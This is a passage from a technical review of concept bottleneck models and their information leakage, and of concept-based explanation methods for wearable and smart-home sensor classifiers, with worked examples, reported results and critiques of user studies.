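A person can correct a concept's value and see the predicted class change. Suppose the probability of "making coffee" is $\sigma(4\,\text{jar}+2\,\text{pour}-3)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The concept predictor gives 0.1 for the jar and 0.9 for pouring, so the probability is 0.31. A carer who saw the wearer open the jar sets the jar value to 1, and the probability rises to 0.94.

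Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on knee X-rays and bird photographs. The models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and classified birds into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| | X-rays: typical error in grade (RMSE) | Birds: wrong species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
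| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Adding a readable middle layer reduced accuracy surprisingly little for the time, and not at all on X-rays. The CBMs got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers that read the attributes from an ordinary network's activations. Koh and colleagues also simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

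However, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse in a joint X-ray model trained with $\lambda=0.01$. A model that bases its grades on concepts such as bone spurs should do better when given the correct values for them.

### How a concept value can carry the class

The usual explanation is leakage, which means that a concept's value contains information that the concept's name does not convey. Suppose the coffee classifier has only one concept, "poured water", and only two classes. People pour water for both coffee and tea, so the true value is always 1 and says nothing about the class. A jointly trained model can get around this:

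| Activity | True value | Predicted value | Rounded | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making coffee | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | Coffee |
| Making tea | 1 | 0.51 | 1 | Tea |

The class predictor only has to learn to output "coffee" when the concept's value is above 0.75. Anyone who checks the concept by rounding its value will find it correct every time. But if the carer sees 0.51 on a tea recording and corrects it to 1, the class changes from "making tea" to "making coffee".

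Training rewards this. If the classes are equally common and the loss is the negative logarithm used earlier, predicting 0.51 instead of 0.99 for tea raises the average concept loss by about 0.33, while the class loss falls from 0.69 to almost zero. This lowers the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below about 2. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't remove the incentive, because a gap between 0.98 and 0.99 would carry the same information and raise the concept loss by only 0.005, although the class predictor would need to be more sensitive.

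*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty measured in bits. It is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the true concepts are known, minus what remains when the predicted values are known too. In the example, this is one bit minus zero, so the whole answer leaks.

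Leakage can also be spread over several concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a classifier that gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, and neither probability looks odd on its own.

### Experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained X-ray models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of that concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained single-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A single number labelled as one clinical finding therefore contained most of the network's information about the grade.

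Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor to answer "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", so the right answer was always no. A second network, given only the two predicted probabilities, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The concept predictor was trained without odd or even labels, but its probabilities were useful because some digits look more like a 4 than others do, and this resemblance happens to be related to whether they are odd.

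Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from accelerometer data by first predicting the concept "increased tremors". If the predicted tremor value is a strong sign of the disease, people reading the model can't conclude from this that tremors themselves are a strong sign.

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the class predictor, which makes a "hard" CBM. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the class. Accuracy was high with probabilities but fell to about 50% with rounded values, as it should when the concepts are uninformative. Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through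 the data, could together carry considerable information about the input.

Havasi and colleagues measured how much rounding lowers accuracy on the bird photographs. Their improved version predicts the concepts one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones.

| Type of CBM | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities, joint, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
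| Probabilities, joint, $\lambda=1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Rounded | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Rounded, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

High species accuracy with low concept accuracy doesn't prove that a model leaks, as they argue, because they count concepts as correct only when all 112 attributes are right at once. A model with 97% accuracy on each attribute would achieve that only about 3% of the time if its errors were independent. It could still identify the species despite a few errors, since 112 attributes are far more than anyone needs to distinguish 200 species. Their other experiment is more convincing. When they supplied the true value of every concept, the joint models that used probabilities still got species wrong, while the rounded models improved.

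### Does "wing pattern" depend on the wing?

A concept value could be free of leakage and still come from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues used integrated gradients and similar methods to find the pixels that affected each bird concept. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training.

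They suspect that heatmap methods may be poorly suited to the job, and the limits of heatmaps described earlier also apply. But training on these labels also does little to make the concept predictor use the wing. Koh and colleagues had cleaned the labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network can then predict "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow from its beak, even in a photograph that hides the wings. The class determines the concept, the reverse of what a CBM diagram suggests, and independent training can't prevent this.

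Some evidence does suggest that predicting through concepts makes a classifier less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues trained models on images with each bird species pasted onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint CBM got 48.2% wrong. Many species share each attribute, so attributes are less closely tied to one background than species are. The CBM still got about 7% of attributes wrong, twice its rate on the original photographs.

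### Measuring leakage, and whether to remove it

Concept and class accuracy cannot reveal leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two CBMs on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda=0.1$ and the other with $\lambda=0.01$. Both predicted every concept and class correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the $\lambda=0.1$ model lost no accuracy, but the $\lambda=0.01$ model fell 67 percentage points below a class predictor trained on true concepts.

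Their main score compares how much the predicted and true values of concept $i$ reveal about the class:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

For "poured water" in the table above, the predicted value provides all the information and the true value provides none, so the score is 1. A companion score makes the same comparison for the information concepts provide about one another. Across eight sets of experiments, the main score's correlation with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but never reached zero in models that passed on probabilities, which is consistent with the arithmetic in the tea example.

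A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a class leakage of 0.052 for a standard CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model (which represents each concept as a vector), and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scores so low because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so it has no bottleneck through which information could leak.

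*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises concept values for retaining information about the input that doesn't help to predict the class. Over six kinds of CBM and three image datasets, it reports higher class accuracy and much less leakage. The leakage result is less certain, because the penalty doesn't apply to leaked information about the class, and because the paper measured leakage with two older scores. According to Parisini and colleagues, those scores are high even for independently trained models with rounded concept values, which cannot leak in this way.

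Some researchers defend leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", a strict CBM will be bad at recognising reptiles, and some leakage may be the only way to make it accurate. He calls leakage benign if the model also responds properly to corrections, and proposes training for this by penalising class errors when all the concepts are set to their true values. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly accepts well-controlled leakage about the class, but regards leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

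The proposal deals with the tea problem, since correcting 0.51 to 1 should no longer ruin a right answer, but it doesn't help someone who reads the values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That is true of how the model got its concept values, but a reader who has the yes-or-no values and the class predictor's weights can work out exactly why a rounded CBM predicted a class, even when the class is wrong. Leakage makes this impossible. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade. If the list has no entry for whether the cancer has spread, the model can learn to encode that information in the value for grade, and a doctor who reads the grade will misunderstand both the tumour and the recommendation.

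Havasi and colleagues handled an incomplete concept list more openly, by adding unnamed yes-or-no values beside the named concepts to hold the missing information. The model was as accurate as leaky models, corrections still worked, and users could estimate how much of the prediction went through the unnamed values.

### Replacing human labels with another model's

Labelling 112 attributes in each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes 1.3 million annotations. Several newer designs avoid this work. As in ConEx, a language model proposes features of each class, and an image-text model looks for them in the training pictures. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared three of these designs in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* Label-free CBMs train the concept layer to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores between picture and phrase. LaBo feeds such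 scores directly into the class predictor. VLG-CBM uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, to label each feature as present or absent and to locate it.

Automatic labelling saves a lot of work, and developers can add a concept by typing a phrase. But "striped wing" then means whatever CLIP associates with those words. The language model can also propose concepts that are irrelevant or that no picture could show. To avoid bad proposals, Debole and colleagues gave every design the dataset's own list of concepts, then compared the automatic labels with human ones. On birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, while CLIP had 0.53 and 0.58. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, the best model reached only about 0.3 on both measures, even though the concepts were as simple as "red" and "sphere". They suspect that such pictures were too unlike the models' training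 data.

The classifiers built on these labels often still did well. In detecting a red pill-shaped object, the label-free CBM had an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a CBM with human labels, but its average concept score was only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the human-labelled CBM. (Debole and colleagues call the concept score an AUC, but an ordinary AUC of 0.31 would be worse than guessing, so it is safer to use the score only for comparison.) In predicting the gender label in a dataset of celebrity faces, VLG-CBM scored 0.98 and the human-labelled CBM 0.95, but VLG-CBM's leakage was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for the human-labelled CBM.

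These designs had almost no measured leakage on the birds, but that doesn't mean they predicted the concepts well. The leakage score measures only the information that predicted concepts add beyond the true ones. If attributes are the same for every bird of a species, a handful of true labels already gives a lot of information about the species, so badly predicted concepts have little chance to add more. The label-free CBM had a leakage of 0.01 on the birds but a concept score of 0.25.

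Larger and newer image-text models would probably give better labels, and Debole and colleagues did not test the largest ones available at the time. Better labels would reduce wrong concept values, but a class predictor could still use the difference between a value of 0.51 and one of 0.99.

### Tying each concept to pictures

All these models leave the step from image to concept hidden. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, make that step visible by tying each concept to example pictures. Their model first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and the face, and compares each part with a set of learned prototypes. If $z$ is the network's code for a part and $e_j$ its code for prototype $j$, the part's match with that prototype is

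$$q_j=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,e_j)\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,e_k)\big)}$$

where sim is a measure of similarity. The probability of concept $l$ is then $\sum_j q_j\,\pi_{jl}$, where $\pi_{jl}$ is the probability that prototype $j$ shows concept $l$. If a part matches a picture of blond hair at 0.9 and one of brown hair at 0.1, the probability of "blond hair" is about 0.9. The model rounds this to yes before predicting the class, which blocks the kind of leakage in the tea example.

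Users get a table showing each prototype's picture beside its concepts. "Brown hair" then means "looks like this picture or that one". To stop a prototype from holding information that its picture doesn't show, the model recomputes the prototype's code from the picture. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real image.

With the table, correcting a prototype repairs every prediction that uses it, whereas correcting a concept in an ordinary CBM repairs only one prediction. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, so a picture of a 1 could become a prototype for "digit is 5". Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

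The cost in accuracy is now small, at least on these datasets:

| | Birds: concepts | Birds: species | Faces: concepts | Faces: class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | – | 64.5% | – | 84.7% |
| CBM | 89.9% | 63.6% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Prototype-grounded model | 90.0% | 63.4% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

The accuracy gap between the CBM and the ordinary network on birds is about one percentage point, compared with 2.4 to 6.8 points in Koh and colleagues' 2020 study. But all the networks here are much less accurate on birds than theirs, so a stronger network might lose more accuracy by predicting through concepts.

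"Verifiable" overstates how much users can check from the pictures. One prototype for faces has the concepts "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". Its picture shows all three, so a user can't tell whether the network matched a new face by colour, by shape or by some texture that nobody would notice. The model still computes similarity from a network's hidden code, and Codella and colleagues had already found that cases close together in such a code don't always look alike to people. For the birds, the model treated the whole image as one part, so it doesn't tie "wing pattern" to the wing. The only evidence that people can check the concepts is a set of example rows in which the concepts are easy to recognise, and there was no test of whether users would spot a wrong one.

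### What the name contributes

Naming an intermediate value does not give it the human meaning of the name. Training on labels makes the value agree with the name on the labelled examples, but the network can reach that agreement by relying on a crow's beak or a resemblance to the digit 4. The name is better treated as a prediction about the model. If a value stands for "spotted breast", it should pass the edited-picture test that Klotz and colleagues used on sparse autoencoders, and the predicted class should respond sensibly when someone sets the value by hand. A CBM makes this second test easy, which is an advantage over an ordinary network. Testing a wrist sensor's concepts would require new recordings, such as one of a person tipping an empty kettle, instead of edited pictures.

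## How are explanations of sensor signals raised to the level of activities and events?

A wrist recording doesn't show objects, so someone looking at seconds 12 to 16 of a gyroscope trace can't tell whether the wearer was turning a jar lid or a door key, or whether the movement began at second 12 or a second earlier. To explain a sensor classifier in terms of activities, a method has to find when each event begins and ends and label it.

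### Events without edges

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) describes a circular problem in segmenting time series. Defining a meaningful pattern requires knowing where segments begin and end, but placing those boundaries requires knowing which patterns to look for. Fixed windows sidestep this problem without solving it. Annotators can instead mark the start and end of every action, but *VCHAR* (Sun, Salami Pargoo and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is laborious and error-prone. Many realistic datasets record only which actions took place during an interval.

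Some methods from image research also fail because of how signal networks work. One such method explains a unit by cutting out the segment of the input that can affect its activation, and then groups similar segments. According to Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, this segment is 343 time steps long in one common type of network. If the recording is shorter than that, the segment can be the whole recording.

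### X-CHAR: sub-activities in order

Jeyakumar and colleagues designed X-CHAR, a classifier that predicts a sequence of sub-activities and then infers the activity from that sequence. The developers choose the sub-activities, and annotators list them in order for each training recording, without marking when each one occurs. As Sun and colleagues describe, X-CHAR matches the list to the signal using a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Speech recognition uses the same loss to match a written sentence to an audio recording.

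Suppose the list for a coffee recording is "opened a jar, poured, stirred". For each window, the network outputs a probability for every sub-activity and for a blank, which stands for none of them. A path picks one of these options per window. Merging repeats and then dropping blanks turns a path into a sequence, so "jar, jar, blank, pour, pour, stir" becomes "jar, pour, stir". The probability of a sequence $s$ is the sum over all the paths $a$ that reduce to it:

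$$P(s\mid x)=\sum_{a\to s}\;\prod_t p_t(a_t)$$

Take a shorter recording with three windows and the list "jar, pour":

| Window | Opened a jar | Poured | Blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Five paths reduce to "jar, pour". The most likely is "jar, blank, pour", with a probability of $0.7\times0.4\times0.8=0.224$. "Jar, jar, pour" and "jar, pour, pour" have probabilities of 0.168 each, "blank, jar, pour" has 0.048 and "jar, pour, blank" has 0.021. The total is 0.629, and training pushes it towards 1 even though nobody has marked where "jar" ends and "pour" begins.

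In the second step, X-CHAR predicts the activity from the sequence. "Jar, pour, stir" might lead to "making coffee", and "tea bag, pour, stir" to "making tea". X-CHAR also gives the user a counterfactual example, which here could be the sequence with the tea bag. This example shows the user that pouring doesn't distinguish making coffee from making tea, which the explanation "the wearer poured water" leaves out. Jeyakumar and colleagues reported that X-CHAR was about as accurate as comparable models without concepts.

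The timing of the sub-activities is less trustworthy than their order, because the CTC loss only requires the right order. In the example, a path that puts window 2 in the jar-opening counts as just as correct as one that puts it in the pouring. X-CHAR draws dashed rectangles around the detected sub-activities on a graph of the acceleration, and readers will naturally take these as the times of the events.

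The network can also output a correct sequence without detecting the steps in it. If every coffee recording in the training data contains the same three steps, the network could recognise coffee by some other cue and then list those steps, much as a concept bottleneck model can infer black wings from a crow's beak. A recording of someone who forgot to stir would be a good test. Kundu and colleagues add that models with built-in explanations, such as X-CHAR, often need carefully designed representations and are harder to transfer to new datasets.

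### VCHAR: sub-activities without order

VCHAR, the system by Sun and colleagues, doesn't need the order either. For each interval, it predicts how likely each "atomic" activity is, and training compares this prediction with the true distribution of activities in the interval:

$$L_{\text{atomic}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\log\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of atomic activities, $p_i$ is the true probability of activity $i$, and $\hat p_i$ is its predicted probability. Reversing the order of events in the interval leaves the loss unchanged. A second loss trains the network to predict the complex activity, such as "making coffee". Sun and colleagues report accuracy competitive with that of earlier methods on three public datasets.

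Opportunity, one of these datasets, shows how much an explanation depends on the vocabulary that people supply. Sun and colleagues list four atomic activities for "making coffee": opening door 1, closing drawer 1, opening door 2 and opening drawer 2. An explanation in these terms would use everyday words and could be perfectly faithful, but it would tell a reader almost nothing about coffee, although someone who knows which drawer holds the coffee would learn more from it.

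VCHAR then turns its outputs into video by putting the detected activities into a prompt, such as one describing someone opening a door while making coffee. An image generator adapted to the setting produces the frames, and the video highlights the body sensor with the highest activation. The video shows a person in a room, but the sensors recorded only motion, so the generator has to fill in the rest. The video would look just as convincing if the network had misclassified one drawer as another. The network's final layer also combines information from all the earlier ones, so a detected door-opening may not be the reason for the label "making coffee".

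### Boundaries where prediction fails

ConceptTime, the model by Abeywickrama and colleagues, tries to find the boundaries automatically. They first train a forecasting network on unlabelled recordings. At every time step it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the next reading of each channel. Once the actual reading $x$ arrives, the program computes what they call predictive surprise, which for one channel is

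$$s=\tfrac12\left(\log\sigma^2+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The same error produces a much larger surprise when the prediction was confident. An error of 0.5 gives a surprise of about 10.2 when $\sigma=0.1$ but only 0.13 when $\sigma=1$. The program places a fixed number of boundaries where the total surprise is highest, with each segment 8 to 40 steps long.

It then describes each segment by statistics such as the average forecast, the average predicted variance, and the shape of the errors. A clustering algorithm groups segments with similar statistics, and the groups (32 by default) are the concepts. A small classifier predicts the class from how closely each segment matches each group. The table compares its accuracy with that of a version with equal-length segments and that of the best black-box model tested.

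| Data | Equal segments | Surprise boundaries | Best black-box model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activities from a smartphone | 83.3% | 88.9% | 97.3% |
| Seizures from EEG | 95.5% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Sleep stages from EEG | 73.4% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| Average of ten mixed datasets | 67.8% | 71.8% | 75.4% |

Flexible boundaries help, but surprise is just one good way to place them. Two other signals from the same forecaster, one of which uses only the predicted variance, gave accuracies within 1.8 percentage points of those from surprise on each of three datasets.

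Abeywickrama and colleagues also say that the useful information lies in how a segment deviates from its forecast, but their experiments on the smartphone data don't support this. The most accurate set of statistics for that data (87.7%) consisted of the average forecasts, the predicted variances and the segment lengths, none of which measures the deviation.

A boundary that is good for classification may not be where a person would put one. Someone who makes coffee every morning may move from unscrewing the lid to reaching for the kettle so predictably that the forecaster would measure no surprise there. Knocking the cup while pouring would produce a lot of surprise. The number of boundaries is also fixed for each dataset, so a recording of someone sitting still gets as many segments as any other.

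The concepts have numbers instead of names. On the EEG data, concept 2 was the most common in seizures and concept 7 in other recordings, but a person still has to work out what each one means, as Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge. They also claim that the concepts are immune to leakage because the steps that produce them never use class labels. This claim is too strong, because Mahinpei and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that probabilities can leak information even without class labels in training, and ConceptTime passes on graded matches of the same kind.

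### C-SHAP: scores for trend, level and scale

Some properties of a signal have no beginning or end. A slow rise over a whole recording affects every reading a little, so a method that scores individual readings spreads the credit thinly and the rise disappears from view. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, therefore compute Shapley values for components of the signal. They split it as follows:

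$$y=\text{Trend}+\text{Bias}+\text{Scale}\times(\text{Slow}+\text{Variance}\times\text{Fast})$$

Trend is a straight line fitted to the signal, and bias is the average level of what remains. Scale is the largest deviation from zero once both are removed. The other components are slow changes, fast changes, and how the size of the fast changes varies over time. To remove a component, C-SHAP replaces it with the same component of another recording, and averages the classifier's output over 100 replacements. Six components have only 64 combinations, so C-SHAP can calculate the Shapley values exactly instead of estimating them.

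Jutte and colleagues applied this method to networks that classify three-second windows from an accelerometer above the right knee as standing, walking, sitting or lying. The networks were 75.8% accurate on average. Of the components, bias and scale mattered most. They interpret bias as the angle of the knee and scale as the amount of movement, which would make sense for these classes. They designed the components to be meaningful to people, but interpreting bias as knee angle still requires knowing where the sensor was and which way it pointed.

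The explanation also changes with the choice of components. For one recording, the split designed by Jutte and colleagues ranked scale first. When they used wavelets, a standard mathematical tool, with the same classifier, a coarse version of the signal ranked first and the component with the fast oscillation scored low. They think this is because wavelets divide the amplitude among several components. They chose the settings of their own split by visual inspection and say that its order may significantly affect the results.

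Replacing components also creates unrealistic inputs, just as replacing correlated channels does. A signal with the average level of someone lying down and the scale of someone walking may be unlike anything in the training data. A single level describes three seconds of sitting quite well, but over a minute of making coffee it would average together the signals from using the jar, the kettle and the spoon.

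### Finding and testing patterns in the activations

ECLAD-ts, by Holzapfel and colleagues, takes its concepts from the classifier's activations. It stretches the activations of several layers to the length of the recording and joins them, so that every time step has one list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups time steps with similar lists. Each group is a concept, and the program can colour the parts of a recording where it occurs.

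ECLAD-ts was tested on artificial recordings in which the patterns separating the classes were known. In one set, a shape interrupted the background in one class and never appeared in the other. The networks classified this set with 100% accuracy. ECLAD-ts found concepts for both the shape and the background, but rated the uninterrupted background as more important. If that rating is right, the networks mostly responded to whether the background was interrupted, and an unfamiliar shape might have had the same effect as the intended one.

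Another test used real recordings of actors who raised and lowered one hand, with or without a prop gun. For a network with 96.6% accuracy, the important concepts coincided with an extra lifting movement by actors with the gun and an overshoot when the others lowered their hand. The names for these movements came from earlier research on the same recordings. With unfamiliar data, users would see coloured stretches of curve and have to work out for themselves what to call them.

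The importance score can be negative even for a concept that is the best evidence for a class. For each channel, the score adds up how much the differences between the class scores would grow if the readings in the concept's stretches rose slightly. Holzapfel and colleagues take a negative score to mean that the concept makes the network less sure. But if a network recognises a class by a downward dip, raising the readings makes the dip shallower and the network less sure, so the dip gets a negative score. Mounting the sensor the other way round and adjusting the network to match would change the score's sign but none of the predictions. The number of concepts is also a weak point, because Holzapfel and colleagues chose it by visual inspection after trying between 3 and 20, and they report that all the methods they compared were sensitive to this choice.

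When people already know which concepts they care about, they can use concept activation vectors instead. Madsen and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network for EEG, taking some concepts from labelled recordings and defining others by anatomy. According to Holzapfel and colleagues, people doing such work annotate or modify recordings so that they contain the concept. Another project avoided the annotation by using filters to create recordings that lack a chosen frequency.

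The vectors only probe a finished network, so they do not change the classifier's accuracy. As with concept vectors in general, it is uncertain what each one represents. For example, a vector trained on recordings with strong gamma activity could instead represent muscle tension, which also adds gamma power. A viewer might notice such a mistake in example photographs, but few people could see it in an EEG trace.

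### STELLE: formulas as concepts

A formula can state exactly what has to happen in a signal and in what order. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, use signal temporal logic, a language that engineers developed for systems such as vehicles. In it, $\mathbf F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some point between $a$ and $b$ time units from now" and $\mathbf G_{[a,b]}$ means "throughout that period". For the coffee recording, with one channel for the speed of twisting and another for the tilt of the hand, a formula might be

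$$\mathbf F_{[0,30]}\big(\text{twist}\ge3\;\wedge\;\mathbf F_{[0,30]}(\text{tilt}\ge60)\big)$$

The formula is satisfied when the wrist twists at a speed of 3 or more within the first 30 seconds and the hand tilts by at least 60 degrees at that moment or within the next 30 seconds. A heatmap could highlight both movements without showing whether their order mattered. The formula specifies the order, and a reader can work out that a twist at speed 2.9 would not satisfy it.

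Each formula also has a robustness, which measures how far a recording is from the borderline between satisfying and violating the formula. For $\mathbf F_{[0,30]}(\text{twist}\ge3)$, robustness is the highest twisting speed in the period minus 3. A peak of 3.5 gives 0.5, and a peak of 2 gives −1.

STELLE, the classifier by Ferfoglia and colleagues, uses randomly generated short formulas as its concepts. It keeps formulas that behave differently from the ones it already has, so nobody selects them for their meaning. It measures how well a recording matches each formula (its robustness) and how unusual that value would be in the other classes. A small neural network combines these numbers into a prediction. To explain the prediction, STELLE uses integrated gradients to pick the most influential formulas and joins them with "and".

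For the ERing dataset, one explanation was $\mathbf F_{[30,40]}(x_1\ge2.156)$, or "at some point between steps 30 and 40, channel 1 reaches 2.156 or more". Ferfoglia and colleagues describe such statements as accessible to everyone regardless of technical background. The grammar is simple, but a reader who doesn't know what channel 1 measures learns only that a number was high.

Averaged over ten datasets, STELLE's accuracy was 64%, compared with 79% for one of the strongest black-box methods. Ferfoglia and colleagues say that interpretability came without a substantial loss of performance, which is hard to square with those figures, although the gap was small on some datasets. They examined the formulas for three:

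| | ERing | BasicMotions | Epilepsy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 84% | 96% | 94% |
| Symbols in the explanation of a correct prediction | 3.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Symbols in the description of a whole class | 8.7 | 30.2 | 101.8 |
| Share of a class that its description covers | 67% | 50% | 75% |

Four symbols make a readable sentence. A hundred do not, even if every one of them has a precise meaning.

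The formulas may also not describe the network's reasons. Before showing an explanation, the program adjusts the thresholds and can reverse a formula so that it separates the recording from the other classes. Ferfoglia and colleagues report that every explanation of a single prediction then separated the recording from the other classes perfectly, even when the network's prediction was wrong. This shows that the formula fits the recording, but not that the network relied on it. The class descriptions are also based on the true labels of the training recordings rather than the network's predictions.

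### Sentences from smart-home sensors

The problem is easier in smart homes, because a sensor on the front door detects something that already has a name. In *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021) used 92 days of data from a home with 28 motion sensors, three door sensors and two thermometers. Their network assigned one of ten activities to each half-hour recording, which was divided into one-minute steps. On average it found only 67% of the examples of an activity, and for eating it found only 38%.

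To explain a label, they ran LIME, SHAP or Anchors, which searches for an "if-then" rule sufficient for the prediction. They then put the top three features into a sentence template. In one sentence based on SHAP, the reasons given for "leaving home" were that the front door was open, there was no movement in the living room 13 minutes later, and the front door was open again a minute after that.

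LIME often selected the same sensor at several neighbouring minutes. Das and colleagues therefore developed LIME+, which ranks different sensors and finds how long each one kept a similar level of importance. The explanation can then include a duration, for example that someone moved near the front door for eight minutes. A reader will probably take this as the length of the event, but it is how long the sensor remained important in LIME+'s scores.

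The templates join the reasons with "because" and "and", which imply relationships that the scores don't contain. As the two-channel example showed, two signals can get equal scores whether the classifier needs both or either one is enough. "The front door was open and someone moved near it" suggests that the classifier needed both.

Das and colleagues report that 92% of the SHAP explanations were accurate, the highest share of the four methods. They counted an explanation as accurate, in the sense of sensible, if at least one of its three sensors was close to where the activity normally takes place. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the explanation captures how the network works. The test can also reject a faithful explanation. LIME explained "sleep" by low temperatures near the kitchen and bathroom, which failed the test, but a home may well cool down at night, and a network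 could learn to recognise sleep from that.

DeXAR, by Arrotta and colleagues, also produces sentences. According to Sun and colleagues, it converts sensor data into images whose parts have a meaning, and a convolutional network classifies the images. An explanation method then finds the parts that mattered to the classification, and the system turns these into text. Because the developers decide what each part stands for, the text describes the parts correctly, but whether those parts are the real reasons for the classification depends on the explanation method, which has all the limits of heatmaps.

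### What the user studies measured

Das and colleagues showed their sentences to 144 people recruited online, who imagined caring remotely for Pat, a person with dementia. For each activity, participants chose the option they preferred from four explanations, one from each method, and a statement that only repeated the label. They chose an explanation 84.3% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from random choice, since four of the five options were explanations. The plain label got 15.7% of the choices and each type of explanation got about 21% on average, so the preference for explanations is modest, although Das and colleagues consider it strong.

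People preferred LIME+ to LIME. Das and colleagues credit the durations that LIME+ adds, saying that both methods used the same features, but their published examples suggest that the features differed. For "cooking", LIME's explanation included the bathroom thermometer twice, whereas LIME+'s included it once and added the pantry door, which is a better reason with or without a duration.

Compared with the label alone, explanations from SHAP and Anchors also made people more confident that the home could track Pat's activity. After reading explanations from LIME or LIME+, people were less inclined to agree that the home had identified the activity correctly. Das and colleagues see this as a drawback, since every label in the study was correct. But anyone who reads that a system recognised cooking by the temperature near the bathroom has good reason to doubt it. Because the study contained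 no wrong labels, it can't show whether SHAP's sentences would have made people equally confident in a mistake. Participants rated how well each statement justified the label but never had to predict a label themselves.

VCHAR's study had 100 participants for each of its three datasets. Sun and colleagues report that people preferred its explanations and found them more intelligible than those of existing methods. The study measured preference and perceived clarity, but a viewer could find a video of someone opening a door easy to follow without knowing which other recordings would get the same label.

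Jeyakumar and colleagues likewise reported, from an online study, that people found X-CHAR's explanations more understandable than those of earlier methods. That doesn't establish that people who read the explanations understood the classifier. Jutte and colleagues have not yet tested C-SHAP with users, and call for studies with both experts and lay people. Baer and colleagues ran a more demanding test for signals, a controlled experiment on whether people can predict the classifier's decisions, which a later section covers.

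## How is it tested whether people grasp what a feature stands for?

The studies of X-CHAR, VCHAR and the smart-home sentences mostly asked people which explanations they preferred or found clear. Researchers who study image networks have more often set tasks with a right answer, so that someone who has misread a feature can get a low score. Four tasks are common:

| Task | What the participant sees | What the participant has to do | Score from guessing |
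| --- | --- | --- | --- |
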